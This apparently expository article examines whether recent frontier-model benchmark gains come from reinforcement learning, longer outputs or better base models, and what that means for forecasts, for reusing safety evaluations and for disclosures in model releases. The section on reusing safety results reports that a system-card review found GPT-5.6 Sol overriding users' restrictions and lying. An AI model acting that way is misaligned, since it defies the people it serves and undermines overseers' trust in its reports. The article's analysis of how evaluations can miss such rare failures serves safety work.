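Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scores 155.9 on Epoch's index and Opus 4.6 scores 155.0, a difference well within the margin of error. Opus 4.7 also produced longer output. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 uses 35 to 40% more tokens than its predecessor at the same price per token.

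In OpenAI's inference chart for o1, the AIME score rises by about 30 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, 35 to 40% more tokens would add about 4 points. This estimate is rough, because the rate comes from another company's model and a single competition, but it suggests that the extra tokens could explain a gain as small as Opus 4.7's even if RL had not improved the model.

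GPT-5.2 is a harder case. It came out four weeks after GPT-5.1 and scored 52.9% on the abstract reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, up from 17.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. Its score on the programming test SWE-bench Verified rose much less, from 76.3% to 80%. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News, in *OpenAIが「GPT-5.2」発表* (2025), reports that OpenAI also added a higher top setting for reasoning effort, "xhigh", to the GPT-5.2 models in its API. If OpenAI tested each model at its highest setting, GPT-5.2 could reason for longer, and some of the jump came from the extra reasoning.

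A higher score is easier to interpret when the model used fewer tokens. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran its own test collection on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at their highest settings. GPT-5.5 scored 60 with about 75 million tokens, and GPT-5.4 scored 57 with about 120 million. Longer answers can't explain that improvement unless their tokenizers differ greatly. It could still come from RL, the base model or both, since GPT-5.5's base also seems to predict code better.

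### Trends that continue after their cause has changed

In June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score on Epoch's index, at 130. Models without reasoning training have improved by about 6 points a year. Extending that trend would have given a forecast of about 139 for the best score in December 2025, but GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155 that month. The forecast would have been too low because reasoning models arrived in September 2024, and the best scores then rose more than twice as fast.

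The release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 led to the opposite mistake. Many people found the model disappointing, and some concluded that larger pretraining runs were no longer worthwhile. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than a smaller Claude model. But GPT-4.5 never had the reasoning training that OpenAI gave its other leading models, so its reception was poor evidence of what a base model of that quality could do after RL. OpenAI's base models then improved steeply in 2026.

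### GPT-4, GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's index

Epoch AI designed the index to compare models released years apart, even after the strongest models score near the maximum on individual benchmarks. For each benchmark, Epoch fits a curve that relates a model's index value to its expected score. The table lists the index next to OpenAI's log-perplexity figures.

| Model | Release | Index | Rise per year since the previous row | Log-perplexity of the base |
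|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | – | about 0.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 | 9.9 | little different from GPT-4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 18.8 | no figure in OpenAI's text; GPT-5.6 Sol, two months earlier, is at roughly 0.82 |

The scores come from different editions of the index. Epoch AI published the score of 167 on a separate page about GPT-6 Astra, after the edition that supplies the other two. Other editions put GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-5.2 at 153.8, which would change the yearly rises to 10.2 and 18.1. A model can also appear in several versions. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, gives GPT-4 a score of 122, which matches the June 2023 version in Epoch's table. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1.

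OpenAI's progress accelerated more than a year before the steep fall in log-perplexity. Its score rose by only about 2 points a year from GPT-4 to the GPT-4o of August 2024, shortly before the first reasoning models, and by 18 points a year from that GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. Progress appears to have nearly doubled in speed once OpenAI's bases improved, but the long period before that improvement combines a slow stretch with a fast one.

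From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, both scored in the same edition, the score rose by 13.5 points a year. If the period is extended to GPT-6 Astra, the rate is back to 18 or 19 points a year. OpenAI thus made fast progress in 2025 with base models that predicted code about as well as GPT-4's, and progressed at a similar pace in 2026 while its base models were getting much better. This suggests that post-training and longer answers drove most of the progress at first, and that better base models contributed more later.

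DeepSeek's models make the first half of this account plausible. The index rose 8.9 points in the five months from V3 to R1-0528, with the same base model. It rose 24 points in the 16 months from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, but OpenAI may have changed its base model in that time.

The table can't show how many points came from each source, however. OpenAI's releases even allow a crude version of the experiment that would be needed, because GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar log-perplexities:

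| | Base close to GPT-4's score | Better base |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning training | GPT-4: 126.2 | GPT-4.5: 137.6 |
| With reasoning training | GPT-5.2: 153.3 | GPT-5.5: 158.7 |

The index rises by 32.5 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5, and the share credited to the better base model depends on whether it is counted before or after the reasoning training. With GPT-4.5 as the intermediate step, the better base comes first and adds 11.4 points, or 35% of the total. With GPT-5.2 as the intermediate step, the reasoning training comes first and the better base adds 5.4 points, or 17%. Both calculations are correct, and there is no basis in the scores for preferring either one.

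The four models also differ in ways the table doesn't show. GPT-4.5 benefited from two more years of work on ordinary chat training than GPT-4, so some of its 11.4 points may not come from its base. Two bases with equal scores on code can differ in other ways. The index also doesn't hold answer length fixed. According to Aigazine, it has used each model's best result across all its settings since an update in March 2026, so a new high-effort mode can raise a model's score without further training.

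### What the answer changes for forecasts

Suppose two forecasters agree that the index is rising by 14 points a year, but one thinks growing RL compute supplies 10 of those points and the other thinks it supplies 4. At the growth rates Epoch AI considered, RL compute grows tenfold three times a year until it catches up with the rest of training, and only 0.6 times a year after that. If each tenfold increase adds the same number of points, RL's yearly contribution falls to a fifth of what it was. The first forecaster should then expect the index to rise by about 6 points a year, and the second by about 11.

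The split is invented, and it treats the two sources as independent, an assumption the experiments on small models contradict. But it shows why forecasters who accept the same past scores can disagree sharply about the next two years.

Toby Ord, who expects the cheap increases in RL to run out, is closer to the first forecaster. Researchers at Epoch AI emphasised that pretraining could start growing again. In October 2025 they told Transformer that they expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. They saw the lull as temporary and caused partly by a shortage of chips. Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs, and probably more, of the roughly 500,000 OpenAI had at the start of that year. That would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when it also needed them to serve users and run experiments.

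The prediction about GPT-6 seems right so far, though outsiders can't confirm it. OpenAI's base models have improved, but the company has not published how much compute it used to train them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of research and large bets on pretraining, RL and alignment, without saying how much each contributed.

Jakub Pachocki is even more optimistic, and thinks AI could speed up pretraining research itself as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz also thinks OpenAI's figures justify more confidence that progress is accelerating and will probably continue to accelerate.

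RL gains may also be worth less outside the tasks a model trained on. Chetan Rane of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies, accepts that some transfer happens but sees "fundamental limitations" in how far RL carries over to new situations. He estimates that RL makes up more than half of the company's training work, up from less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). Rane expects models from different companies to diverge as each chooses its own tasks. If he is right, a forecast of one overall index will be a poor guide to how good a particular model will be at a specific task such as accounting.

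The 2026 scores are evidence against the simple prediction that progress would slow once RL compute became large. They are weaker evidence against Ord's mechanism, because better base models could have made up for shrinking returns from RL. The base models have also been improving steeply for less than a year, which is too short to treat as a stable trend.

### Reusing safety results

If a developer thoroughly tests one model and then releases a second on the same base, whether it can safely reuse the earlier results depends on what the tests measured.

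Findings about what the pretraining data contained are the most likely to carry over from one model generation to the next. If both models have the same base weights, an audit of which private documents or hazardous texts those weights were trained on still applies, provided that the developer added no such material later. Tests of what a model will reveal are less likely to carry over, since post-training alone made DeepSeek's Dev1 and R1-Zero differ widely on factual recall.

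A developer can reasonably start by assuming that a new model can carry out any dangerous task its predecessor could. Evidence that the predecessor could not do a task goes out of date much sooner, because RL can turn a rare success into a reliable one. Even if the old model failed all 100 attempts at an attack, the developer could not assume that the next version would fail too.

Tests of refusals, honesty and instruction-following need to be repeated after any substantial RL, because RL directly changes how a model tends to behave. DeepSeek's R1, for example, follows precise instructions far better than R1-Zero does. Microsoft says it built safety and helpfulness training into the RL runs for MAI-Thinking-1 and tested the model with simulated attacks throughout. In a process like that, any further RL can change how often the model refuses requests, even if the developer only aims to improve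 its mathematics.

OpenAI reportedly decided to keep the base model of the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which suggests that the company thought more post-training could fix what was wrong.

A model's results can depend on how much it thinks as well as on its weights. On BullshitBench, which tests whether models push back on plausible-sounding questions that make no sense, GPT-5.5 pushed back about 45% of the time, roughly the same as GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more compute on each answer, pushed back only about 35% of the time. The Decoder also reports that all three GPT-5.6 models got better at exploiting software flaws on the ExploitGym test as their reasoning effort increased. A safety result at one effort level therefore can't be assumed to hold at a higher one.

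Developers reuse documentation more readily than test results. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro relies on the Gemini 3 Pro card for the training data but reports new safety tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card describes the models' RL only in general terms. OpenAI compares the new models with the latest versions of earlier ones, so the values for the earlier models may differ from those it published at launch. If a developer updates a model without renaming it, the published safety results can become out of date.

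New tests can also find that a more capable successor behaves worse in ways that matter to its users, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6*, a review of the system card, describes a tendency to override users' restrictions and a problem with lying, in a model that is otherwise a substantial improvement on GPT-5.5. Sol probably has a different base from GPT-5.5, so it isn't evidence about RL alone.

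A quick recheck may miss such problems. If a new model ignores a restriction in 1% of sessions, a test of 50 sessions has a 61% chance of showing no violations, while a test of 300 has a 5% chance. A developer that reuses old results and adds a small spot check will catch large changes in behaviour but could easily overlook a rare and serious one.

### What a release would have to state

Four pieces of information would make most comparisons between two releases much fairer. Developers have published something close to each of them, but rarely all four for the same model.

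| Information | What readers could learn from it | A published example |
|---|---|---|
| The starting checkpoint, and whether the earlier release used exactly the same weights | Whether the base changed | Cursor named the Kimi K2.5 checkpoint for Composer 2.5 |
| Any added pretraining, with the number of tokens and kind of data | Whether an old base is still the same starting point | DeepSeek gave 839 billion tokens for V3.1 |
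| RL compute, including the compute for generating attempts | How much more RL the new model had | DeepSeek gave the GPU-hours for R1-Zero and R1 |
| Scores for both models at the same token budgets | How much of the gain remains at equal answer length | OpenAI gave the change in score and in tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra |

The RL figure should also cover any model that the developer distilled into the release, since distillation could otherwise hide most of the RL.

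More reports now give token counts alongside benchmark scores. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra gained 6.2 points over GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, the company's internal test of professional work, with 22% fewer output tokens. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists GPT-6 Astra's score of 57 beside the 54.3 million tokens it used. With only one score and token count per model, readers can rule out longer answers as the cause of a gain when the newer model used fewer tokens, but they can't measure how much longer answers contributed when it used more.

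Scores at several token budgets would show how much of a gain comes from a larger budget. Suppose an old model scores 60, 68 and 74% when limited to 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, and a new one scores 66, 74 and 80%. If the developer advertises the old model's score at 16,000 tokens and the new one's at 32,000, the gain looks like 12 points, but it is 6 at equal budgets. If the developer also confirmed that both models started from the same checkpoint with no added pretraining, readers could credit those 6 points to post-training. If the base had changed, readers would also need a score for the new base trained with the old post-training recipe, which only the developer could produce.
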